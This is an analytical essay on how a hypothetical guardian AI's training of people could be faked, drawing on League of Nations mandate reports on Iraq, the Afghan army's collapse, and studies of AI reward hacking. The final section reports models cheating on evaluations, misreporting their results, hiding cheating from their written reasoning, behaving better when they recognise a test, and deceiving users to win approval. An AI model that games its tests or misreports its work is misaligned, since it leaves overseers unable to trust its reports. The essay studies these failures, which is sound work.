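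A guardian that wanted people to cope without it could write excellent drills, since it could easily invent thousands of varied emergencies. But if it also wrote the lessons, it could choose emergencies that looked new to trainees and examiners but that the lessons had quietly prepared the trainees for. Aviation regulators had test pilots who knew what a real stall felt like and could reject an unrealistic simulator. Examiners could not judge the guardian's drills this way, because nobody would have lived through the loss of a guardian.

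## The League of Nations mandates, whose guardians reported on their own wards

After the First World War, the victorious governments took over territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost. They agreed to govern them as trustees for the League of Nations, an association of states founded in 1920, and in some territories they had a duty to prepare the people for independence. A group of experts in Geneva checked the trustees' work but got most of their evidence from the trustees themselves, whereas aviation regulators could ask a test pilot whether a simulated stall felt real.

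### Article 22 and the three classes of territory

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, set out the rules in a single article, which the United Nations has republished as *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. The article refers to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", whose well-being and development formed a "sacred trust of civilization". Advanced nations would act as their tutors. The article describes three kinds of territory, which officials came to call A, B and C mandates.

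| Class | Territories | Role of the governing power | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain former parts of the Turkish Empire | Advice and assistance to provisionally recognised nations | When they can stand alone |
| B | Other territories, especially in Central Africa | Full administration, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade | None |
| C | South West Africa and some South Pacific islands | Rule under its own laws, as part of its own territory | None |

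Every governing power had to send the League's Council an annual report on each of its territories. The Permanent Mandates Commission examined these reports, questioned a representative of the government that had written them, and advised the Council.

### Thirteen territories that stayed under mandate

Seven powers governed fourteen territories under the mandate system, according to *The Guardians*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historian Susan Pedersen. Only Iraq became an independent state while the League was in charge, according to *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, the Wilson Center's notice of a talk by Pedersen.

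Bentwich (1934), in *The development of the "B" and "C" mandates*, repeated his earlier view that there was no question at present of ending any of the B or C mandates. He also considered them a more complete and lasting vindication of the mandate idea than the A mandates. A well-informed supporter could therefore call the system a success in territories where the governing powers had no plans for independence.

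Syria and Lebanon were A territories, so France had a duty to prepare them for independence. In 1931 its representative told the Commission that their mandate would probably end before very long, but it was still in force when the Commission stopped work in 1939. This doesn't prove that France deliberately slowed the preparation, but the Covenant set no deadline, so France faced no penalty under it for delay. Under the mandate terms in the earlier table, we would expect slow teaching when a guardian's role ends as soon as its wards pass the test for independence.

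### Why Britain wanted to leave Iraq

Britain, which governed Iraq, did the opposite and argued that its ward was ready. It had first promised to support Iraq's entry into the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. In 1929, after this promise failed to satisfy Iraqi nationalists, Britain dropped the condition. In June 1930 it signed a treaty of alliance with Iraq that would take effect when Iraq joined the League. The Commission didn't finish its general conditions for ending a mandate until June 1931, after Britain had made its decision and negotiated the terms of its departure.

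Britain kept control of crucial economic concessions and military rights by coming to an agreement with Iraq's nationalist elites, according to the Wilson Center notice. It also avoided further irritating scrutiny from Geneva this way.

The other powers had reason to hold on to their territories because they would lose something when their mandates ended. Britain had arranged to keep much of what it valued in Iraq, so the mandate was now mainly a burden, and Britain gained by reporting that Iraq was ready for independence. A guardian AI could be in the same position if people still depended on its equipment after its duty to train them ended.

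### How the Commission tested Iraq

In the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931), the Commission wrote that whether a people is fit to stand alone is a question of fact, which only careful observation over a sufficient period can settle. It then listed five conditions that must hold throughout the territory.

Five months later it applied them to Iraq. In its special report, published in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), it admitted that it had "no opportunity of observing at first hand" how Iraq's administration and laws worked in practice. It had to rely on Britain's annual reports, a special British report on Iraq's progress since 1920, the answers of British representatives, and petitions with Britain's comments on them.

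| Condition | Main support for the finding | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | A British statement | Met, since the Commission had no information to the contrary |
| Ability to keep its territory and independence | League membership and the alliance with Britain | Met with this help, though Iraq's own forces were too weak |
| Ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | A British statement about the army and police | Met, since the Commission had no information to the contrary |
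| Enough money for normal government | British financial information | Probably met, but no opinion on an untested financial system |
| Laws and courts that give equal justice to all | Existing courts and a 1931 judicial agreement with Britain | Met, subject to improvements and continued guarantees |

The second condition is the clearest case of measuring assisted competence. Iraq couldn't defend itself against an invader, so the Commission counted the help that other countries would give. It had some reason to, since few small states could repel a large one alone. But the only ally it named was Britain, the guardian that was supposed to be leaving, and the alliance allowed British bases to stay. Heitzig and Potham's formula similarly counts an AI's help as part of a person's own power.

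For the first and third conditions, the Commission accepted Britain's word because nothing contradicted it. Under that rule, a country passes more easily when its examiners know less about it.

Some members had doubts. JTA's *Palestine to Be Left as Only State Under a Mandate* reports that one of them, Pierre Orts, questioned whether Iraq could govern itself. He pointed out that Britain's own report for 1929 didn't fully support the claim that it could, and contained many unfavorable remarks about the country's leaders and people.

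The Commission agreed to consider releasing Iraq from the mandate only because Britain had declared that it would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of the confidence placed in it. The promise showed that Britain was willing to stake its reputation on Iraq, but it couldn't improve Iraq's courts or show the Commission how they worked. The report doesn't mention any penalty for Britain if its judgment turned out to be wrong.

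The Commission also had to decide whether the treaty left Iraq independent. It found some of the terms "somewhat unusual", but concluded that Iraq's obligations did not explicitly infringe its independence. That conclusion does not cover the control a stronger ally can exercise without writing it into a treaty.

### Petitions answered by the governing power

People in a mandated territory could complain to the League, which in principle gave the Commission a source of evidence other than the guardian. In 1930 and 1931 the Commission received petitions from Kurds in Iraq, some of whom wanted an independent state and others autonomy. Several of the petitions described intimidation and violence during elections in the town of Sulaimaniya.

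The petitions reached the Commission through Britain, which added its own observations. Britain disputed the petitioners' right to speak for most Kurds and asserted that the alleged acts of violence were either imaginary or justified by the victims' behaviour. William Rappard, the member who reviewed the case, wrote that he had never felt the weakness of the procedure more keenly. He concluded that because an impartial investigation was impossible, the Commission was "bound to accept the reassuring statements" of the governing power.

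But he didn't dismiss the petitioners. He thought Kurdish discontent was real and feared it would spread once Britain no longer restrained the Iraqi government. Some of the government's tolerance might have depended on Britain's presence, and nobody could see how it would treat minorities on its own until Britain left.

The Commission had a similar problem with Western Samoa, where many people had refused to cooperate with New Zealand's rule. The Commission complained that the answers from New Zealand's representative gave it no clear picture of conditions there. He replied that the absence of additional information seemed to imply that nothing new had happened. The Commission also declined to reopen several complaints about Samoa because courts had already dealt with them.

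When a guardian has an interest in the outcome, as in these cases, a report that serves that interest can be much weaker evidence than one that goes against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner thinks a country is as likely as not to be ready. Its guardian wants to leave, and would report it ready 99 percent of the time if it were ready and 90 percent of the time if it were not. A favourable report then raises the examiner's estimate from 50 to only about 52 percent. An unfavourable report would lower it to about 9 percent, because this guardian is ten times as likely to make one if the country is not ready.

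Britain's most useful evidence was therefore its admissions, such as the critical remarks that Orts found in the 1929 report and the British representative's acceptance that the courts needed improvement. If a guardian wanted to stay, its favourable reports would be the informative ones. The Commission could guess which answer Britain preferred in 1931, but people examining a guardian AI might not know whether it wanted to stay or leave, and so wouldn't know which of its statements to discount.

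The Commission could at least ask questions, but even that depended on money from the League's member governments. To save money, their Assembly provided for only one session in 1932. The Commission warned that it would be "absolutely unable" to do its work if this continued.

### Iraq after independence

Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932, which ended the mandate. The 1930 treaty allowed Britain to keep military bases there and left Iraq dependent on Britain, according to History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State*. Foreign armies continued to act with impunity in Iraq, and the Iraqi army became a tool of repression at home.

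The Assyrians were among its first victims. They were a Christian minority, many of whom had fled Turkey during the First World War and later served in British-led forces in Iraq. In August 1933, ten months after independence, Iraqi troops and irregulars killed Assyrian villagers at Simele and elsewhere in the north. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

The Commission had foreseen a danger to minorities, though it didn't predict these killings. At its June 1931 session, someone had suggested posting a League representative in Iraq to supervise the guarantees for minorities. The Commission's final report instead recommended a formal declaration by Iraq, with a right of petition and a right for Council members to raise violations. These measures could bring a massacre to the Council's attention, but they put nobody in northern Iraq to warn of one.

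The condition on public peace was also the wrong test, because an army can be strong enough to keep order and still murder the people it is supposed to protect. Britain's representative had assured the Commission only that the army and police could handle anything reasonably foreseeable. A guardian AI's examiners could make the same mistake if they checked that a town could run its own police force but not how the police treated an unpopular minority.

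Nobody can know whether a longer mandate would have saved the Assyrians. Britain might have restrained the Iraqi army for a few more years and then left them in the same danger. Continued foreign rule might also have increased resentment of a minority that had served with the British.

### What international supervision achieved

The mandates system did more good than its handling of Iraq suggests. It made colonial governments explain themselves to foreigners every year, which they had seldom had to do before. In 1931, for example, the Commission asked about subsidies that French Togoland and the Cameroons were paying to institutions, and France's representative defended most of them as valuable propaganda for the territories. The Commission couldn't cancel the payments, but anyone could read about them in its published minutes.

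*The Guardians* (Pedersen, 2015) has chapters on the French bombing of Damascus and on a Pacific people's rejection of foreign rule. According to Times Higher Education, Pedersen argues that the League's supervision made imperial government more burdensome and helped establish statehood as the norm. Many people then began to ask whether direct rule was worth the trouble. In *Booked*, an interview with Pedersen, Shenk says League officials helped destroy the imperial order they had set out to protect.

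A written standard of independence could also affect territories that hadn't met it. After Britain proposed to release Iraq, the Commission discussed what this might mean for Syria and Palestine. According to a United Nations report, the International Court of Justice later held that South West Africa still needed supervision although the League's supervisory body had disappeared, and that the United Nations could take over the task.

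Still, the extra burden gave powers a reason to govern better, but it also gave Britain a reason to leave Iraq before anyone outside had properly tested the country's readiness. A self-sufficiency mandate with frequent, unpleasant inspections might likewise encourage a guardian AI to declare people ready too soon.

### How a guardian AI would differ from the governing powers

The governing powers had conquered many of these territories and had economic and military interests there. An AI need not want oil, bases or prestige. Without such motives, it might not want to keep people dependent or to release them early, although it could still have the other reasons for hollow compliance discussed earlier, such as saving effort.

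The idea that a people had to be ready for self-rule was itself suspect. Article 22 classed whole peoples as unable to stand alone, and many of them rejected this. Arab leaders in Palestine, for instance, demanded a government responsible to an elected council. Under the League's tests, peoples had to earn self-rule from foreigners, who could withhold it by finding another fault. People under a guardian AI might really be unable to purify their water without it, and examiners could establish this without deciding whether those people deserved to govern themselves. But if people could dismiss the guardian only once it judged their practical skills sufficient, it too could withhold self-rule by finding another fault.

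The examiners would depend on the guardian for information even if it were neither greedy nor prejudiced. Britain could have answered every question honestly, and the Commission still could not have seen an Iraqi court at work. The Commission could, however, consult newspapers, petitioners and several rival governments. If a guardian AI ran the world's communications as well as its water supply, even complaints about the guardian would reach the examiners through it, as the Kurdish petitions reached the Commission through Britain.

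## The Afghan army, trained to stand alone and dependent on its trainers

Unlike the League's commissioners, who never saw an Iraqi court at work, American officers saw the Afghan army up close. They trained it, supplied it and fought beside it for almost twenty years, with the declared aim of building a force that could defend the country without them. But they rated it on scales that didn't measure how it would fight alone, and it collapsed in August 2021 as they left.

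### Ninety billion dollars and an unknown number of soldiers

*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, puts the cost of those forces at nearly $90 billion since 2002. The money paid for an army, an air force and a police force, with about 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled until 2001, took 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days. When President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August 2021, six of the army's seven corps had already surrendered or dissolved. The Defense Department's inspector general told Congress that the collapse came faster than American intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban had expected (Storch 2023).

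The army didn't fall for lack of hardware. The Taliban captured roughly $7.1 billion worth of American-supplied equipment, according to Defense One (2025).

The number of soldiers is much less clear. In July 2021, President Biden spoke of nearly 300,000 serving members of the Afghan forces. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, later estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were available. Some of the others were "ghost soldiers", who existed only on the payroll. In the spring of 2019, the American-built payroll system listed fewer than 80,000 army personnel eligible for basic pay, while the defence ministry's records showed about 181,000. The Defense Department said changes to the staffing list might explain the difference.

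The police figures from the same system barely moved in the last weeks of the war.

| Date in 2021 | Police on the payroll system | Reported present for duty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% |

By the end of July the government had lost about half of its districts, and it fell the day after the last entry. On paper, the police force had grown by about a thousand people.

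### Four rating systems in ten years

The American-led coalition also rated how well Afghan units could fight. The first rating system that SIGAR describes, the Capability Milestones, ran from 2005 to 2010 and had four levels. A unit could earn the top rating even if it needed specified assistance to carry out its missions. At the next level a unit needed routine assistance, and below that it could manage only part of a mission and relied on support.

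The system also gave Afghan units a reason not to improve, because better ratings led the coalition to withdraw its support. With a guardian AI, the teacher rather than the pupils might slow the training, if its role ended once people were judged independent.

In 2010 the coalition introduced the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool and changed its ratings four times in three years. The table shows the main changes at the top and bottom of the scale.

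| Date | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Effective with advisors | Ineffective |
| July 2010 | Independent | Ineffective |
| October 2010 | Independent | Established |
| August 2011 | Independent with advisors | Established |

Any unit that exists is "established", so after October 2010 the scale had no rating for a unit that couldn't do its job. SIGAR calls the rating "independent with advisors" self-contradictory. It was arguably more honest than plain "independent", since it at least included the advisers. But the scale now had no rating for a unit that could do without advisers, which was what the programme was meant to produce.

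A third system, used from 2013 to 2015, had "fully capable" as its top rating. A fourth began in January 2015 and put "sustainable" above "fully capable", so a unit that kept the label "fully capable" dropped from the best rating to the second best. The systems also had different thresholds and covered different levels of command. Nobody could use them to follow the army's progress over ten years.

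None of the ratings adequately measured leadership, corruption, or dependence on support such as air strikes, medical evacuation, intelligence and supply by air. The coalition provided most of this support, so the ratings mainly showed how well the Afghan army performed with help.

### Credit for operations that Americans supported or led

From 2009, Afghan and coalition troops had to fight together. SIGAR found that Afghan units received credit for successes that American forces had led. It cites an article alleging that some American units left Afghans out of the planning and took along just enough of them to make an operation look Afghan.

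General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the coalition, told a Senate committee in April 2013 that Afghan forces were leading 80 percent of conventional operations. Eleven months later he told the same committee that those forces would begin to deteriorate once coalition troops left, and that only the pace was in doubt. Both statements could be true, because the Afghans were leading those operations with American help and the later warning was about what they could do without it.

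Ghani may not have understood how much the Afghan army depended on the United States. According to an official close to him, he heard that the army carried out 95 percent of its operations independently and assumed that this included supply, reconnaissance and air support. He realised only in the last months that the United States provided nearly everything except the men doing the fighting.

The record of the Afghan commandos, the army's best units, could mislead in another way. By July 2020 they carried out almost all their missions independently, because joint missions with American troops had stopped. The number of independent missions was roughly the same as a year earlier, and the total had fallen by about half. If 50 of 100 missions are independent in one year and 50 of 50 in the next, the independent share doubles although the commandos do nothing more by themselves. Even the independent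 missions relied on American supplies.

### What stopped when the contractors left

The February 2020 Doha agreement between the United States and the Taliban required American contractors to leave along with the troops. Much of the Afghan air force depended on those contractors. Afghan mechanics knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter and did most of its maintenance, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the United States was already replacing the Mi-17 with the more complicated American Black Hawk, partly because of its dispute with Russia over Crimea. The change moved the expected date of self-sufficiency to 2030 at the earliest.

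In 2020, foreign contractors still did all the maintenance on the Black Hawks. General Sami Sadat, a former Afghan commander, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the helicopters were grounded within months of the contractors leaving.

The loss of aircraft hurt the rest of the army too. The Taliban threatened the roads, so many outposts could get supplies only by air. Soldiers ran out of ammunition, food and water, and some died because nobody could fly them to a hospital. Commanders sent the commandos, who were equipped for 72 hours, to hold threatened checkpoints and kept them there longer, so they ran short of supplies as well.

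Contractors had also controlled the computerised inventory, because American officials feared theft. Former Afghan officials said their staff had almost no way to find out what was in the depots after the contractors left. Ammunition might be in a warehouse, but nobody would know which one. The Defense Department never gave SIGAR definitive data on how much access Afghans had before the withdrawal.

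The department had pointed out in 2020 that the American military also relies on maintenance contractors. SIGAR rejected the comparison because the Americans use American contractors, while the Afghans relied on foreign ones. Likewise, the danger for a self-sufficiency mandate is relying on outside help that would disappear with the guardian. A town that buys spare parts from another town is in a better position than one whose guardian makes them.

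### Why the trainers kept stepping in

Most advisers stayed for six to twelve months, and it could take them three months to build a good working relationship with their Afghan counterparts. An adviser who let a unit struggle to learn would see the losses during his tour, while the benefits might come after he had gone home. The AI tutors described earlier were rewarded in a similar way, and they stopped setting independent work. SIGAR describes the twenty-year effort as ten two-year efforts, each with its own short-term goals.

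Superiors also wanted good news. In 2009 President Obama sent more troops and announced that they would begin to withdraw in 2011, so the Afghans had to look ready by then. Pressure to show gains during these years often led to selective or overly positive reporting, and some of the assessment systems required staff to rate their own performance.

Letting a unit fail could also get people killed or lose a city. American troops filled the gaps with air strikes, medical evacuation and leadership. "Maybe the coaches became the players," General John Nicholson told SIGAR. The American help won some battles but kept Afghans from learning to manage without it.

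The same thing happened in administration. When Afghan officials stole fuel, the Americans took over the contracts, so the Afghan government lost the chance to solve the problem itself. Afghanistan International, summarising an official American inquiry, reports that contractors, American agencies and military units often worked through parallel systems that bypassed Afghan officials.

Early in 2015 the coalition reduced its air support and withdrew advisers from the lower levels of the army. This was an unplanned test of how the army would fight with less help, and within nine months the Taliban had captured the city of Kunduz and an entire army corps had collapsed. The United States sent special forces and aircraft to retake the lost ground and postponed its departure. This was a reasonable way to save a city, but it also restored the help that had hidden the army's weakness. After another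 rescue, in Ghazni in 2018, President Ghani had grounds to believe that the Americans would always step in.

No one had to plan this dependence. An adviser who calls a helicopter for a wounded soldier is acting honestly, and an officer who reports a victory may be reporting a real one. An official who wants the troops home has little reason to ask whether the Afghans or the Americans won it. The ghost soldiers were fraud, and SIGAR says the military used its ratings to create an illusion of progress. But Afghan units would have depended on American aircraft even if every report had been honest.

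A guardian AI's overseers might not object if it stepped in to save lives during a drill. If they had promised the public that people were learning to cope, they would be happy with a record of 95 successes in 100 and might not want to fund an inquiry that could lower it to 30.

Unlike in the invented water drill, the weakness here was known. In 2017, after more than $70 billion of spending, SIGAR warned that the Afghan forces could not yet secure their own country. In December 2020 the Defense Department reported that the air force would still need contractors. An authority can receive an accurate warning and still act as if the favourable ratings were true.

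### Other explanations for the collapse

Besides removing American help, the Doha agreement excluded the Afghan government from the negotiations and led to the release of 5,000 Taliban prisoners. American air strikes fell by 78 percent in 2020, and almost half of that year's strikes came before the signing. Many soldiers concluded that they were going to lose. Local officials, elders and commanders negotiated the surrender of most districts, so the Taliban often didn't have to defeat the army in battle.

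In an interim report quoted by VOA, the inspector general called the decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the army's collapse. The inspector general added in the same sentence that the Afghan forces still couldn't sustain themselves, so this explanation overlaps with the argument about dependence. But an army can have the skill to fight and still give up when its ally makes a deal with the enemy, and a guardian AI that broke down would not have negotiated with anyone first. The collapse is therefore stronger evidence about people's willingness to go on than about their skills, though they would need both after a guardian's failure.

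Corruption weakens the case further. Some soldiers had gone unpaid for months, and commanders skimmed money from food and fuel contracts. Theft on this scale could ruin an army that had never relied on foreign helicopters. In its final report, SIGAR (2026) also blames American alliances with corrupt strongmen for strengthening the insurgency. However, the corruption does support the point about hollow ratings, because the ratings left it out.

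Afghanistan's political leaders made the army's problems worse. The day after Kabul fell, Biden said that those leaders had given up and fled, and that the army had sometimes collapsed without trying to fight, Task & Purpose reported. Ghani often replaced commanders and relied on a small circle with no military background. Former officials told SIGAR that people kept bad news from him because it made him angry. Like other overseers, he received mostly favourable reports, though this was largely his own doing.

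Many of these accounts come from former Afghan officials and retired American generals, who have reputations to protect. The Defense and State Departments mostly refused to answer the inspector general's questions, and the Defense Department disputed some of the conclusions. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) describes plans to seek the release of unpublished government records, and the commission expects to publish its final report in August 2027.

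Nobody can work out from one army's collapse how much each cause contributed. The helicopters are better evidence than the collapse as a whole, because a Black Hawk without mechanics stays on the ground even if morale is high and the president is good. The commandos, however, count against a simple rule that help makes people weak. They worked longest and most closely with American trainers and became the army's most effective units, although they too needed American planning, intelligence and supplies.

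## Current AI models that aim at the score or at approval

Unlike the American advisers in Afghanistan, a guardian AI would have no short tour of duty to finish, but it would have whatever tendencies its training gave it. Developers now train AI models largely by rewarding high scores and answers that people like. A guardian that aimed at its score might secretly help people during a drill, and one that aimed at approval might keep doing things for people who would rather not learn to do them themselves. Existing models show some of both tendencies.

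### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

In reward hacking, an AI raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example in which a digital claw hovered in front of a ball, so a human observer thought the claw had grabbed it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had more difficulty testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result is a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

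METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden tests and code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

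| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The last is nearly seven working weeks, although the tasks take people a day at most.

Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, just as recording 95 successes in the water drill overstates what the households can do. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, just as 30 of the households could have managed without the guardian's help. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR could at least publish three figures because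 it had caught the cheating, whereas examiners who missed the guardian's hidden support would have only the figure of 95.

METR also depended on OpenAI, whose model it was testing. OpenAI provided the access, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

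### Cheating when an honest pass is impossible

Cheating on a coding task might only reflect careless problem-solving, so an experiment that Rogero describes is better evidence that some models aim at the score itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, trained the model o3 on assumptions about what users and developers each preferred and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

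In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how their scorer worked.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat on the institute's own security tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model working on a task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security.

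A mandate could also set an impossible task by accident, like the household drill's pass mark of 90, which honest teaching couldn't reach.

AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models didn't reliably admit the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An examiner who asked a guardian whether it had helped during a drill could also get an unreliable answer, since a guardian that holds the reservoir pressure steady every day might not count this as help.

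The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AI agents also cheat outside tests. Rogero reports that researchers at Transluce examined records of real coding work and found agents telling users they had succeeded when they hadn't.

### Lower rates by the end of 2026

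The newest comparisons give much lower rates for some models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results of the security company Gray Swan's tests of leading models in 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety. The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives figures from a benchmark that was still in progress.

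| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | peralice's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | about 30% |
| Grok (version 4.7 in Gray Swan's test) | 50.9% | 78% | – |
| Gemini (3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test) | 62.8% | 75% | – |

Opus 5.5 cheated about seven times as often in peralice's benchmark as in Gray Swan's, so none of these figures is a general rate of cheating. The differences between companies are still large. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's comparison, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. This fits AISI's finding that cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability and seemed to depend heavily on how developers trained each model, so a very capable guardian wouldn't necessarily cheat.

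A low cheating rate can also mean that the model recognised the test. peralice added a line to one environment where Fable 5.2 had an obvious chance to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have taken the line as a hint about what the task required.

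If the result holds up, it weakens the case for checking a guardian by tempting it. Examiners might give the guardian an obvious chance to provide hidden support, see it decline, and wrongly trust all its other drills.

peralice nearly made a similar mistake. When the grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's own account sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the numbers it claimed to have used were slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

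METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse tendencies. But METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer lapses, since they could have learned to evade detection. Outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether they had.

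### What training and instructions can change

A ranking of finished models doesn't show which part of their training reduced the cheating. Experiments that vary one part at a time provide some evidence.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models cheated less if they trained on easier problems, and that doubling the training didn't bring the cheating back. Presumably a model that can often earn the reward honestly has less to gain from a shortcut, which again suggests an unreachable pass mark is dangerous.

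*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports another improvement, this time in training where an AI judge gives the reward. It also warns that a few problems with exploitable scoring may teach a model a habit that spreads to other problems. A guardian could likewise learn to fake drills from the few that were easy to fake.

Teaching a model good character in advance doesn't seem to be enough to keep it from learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained a small open model to follow a written description of how it should behave, then trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model still learned to cheat.

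Developers can also penalise a model when its written reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. But Rogero notes that this can teach the model to keep cheating and disguise its reasoning.

Telling a trained model not to cheat has mixed results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, and judges found reward hacking in 57 percent of the agents' decisions. An instruction to produce valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

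*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) had more success by combining a written policy with a way to report faulty tasks. Across eight models, cheating fell from 23.6 to 5.3 percent. Six stopped cheating completely, and the other two were both Gemini models. The reporting option gave the models something acceptable to do when they couldn't pass. In the chlorine example, a guardian that saw a volunteer adding too much could report the mistake to the examiners instead of secretly correcting the dose.

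### Approval in 1.5 million conversations

An AI that aims at people's approval instead of a test score can be rewarded for making decisions its users would otherwise make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group.

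One AI model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three dangers: that the assistant might confirm false beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions and actions, for instance by writing every message to a romantic partner. In a check, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human raters' ratings.

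Severe cases were rare. Confirming false beliefs, the most common danger, was rated severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two dangers were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software.

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. Signs that the effect had occurred were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

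The study also rated users' reliance on Claude. In severe cases, people consulted it before almost every action, asking, for instance, whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance showed that the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

The study was not designed to measure lost skills. Under its definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains a satellite navigator has lost no power, as long as they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. A whole town could likewise forget how to prime a pump, and the study might count no loss. The self-sufficiency mandate, however, is about whether people can manage when the navigator and the pumps stop working.

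### How approval can favour dependence without a plan

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations rated moderate or severe for any of the three dangers got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The result changed when people noticed the harm. When users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, they rated the conversation far below average. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, apparently because they hadn't realised it was false.

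These ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful parts. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Still, even a small preference could have a large effect if developers trained on it. Suppose people with a broken pump ask an AI for help. At first, half of its replies teach them to fix the pump and half arrange for a robot to do it. People approve of 70 percent of the lessons and 80 percent of the robot repairs. If each round of training scales each type of reply's share in proportion to its approval rate, robot repairs make up 79 percent of replies after ten rounds and 94 percent after twenty.

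An AI trained for approval could make people dependent on it without wanting to, or even predicting that they will forget how to mend a pump. People give their approval within minutes, while the harm from not learning may appear years later. If they rated the replies only after the robots had broken down, training would probably favour replies that taught them to mend the pump themselves.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use if the user would reward it for doing so.

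When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them, gave them that advice, and behaved properly with the rest. The researchers had described the 2 percent as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. An inspector who sampled a few conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

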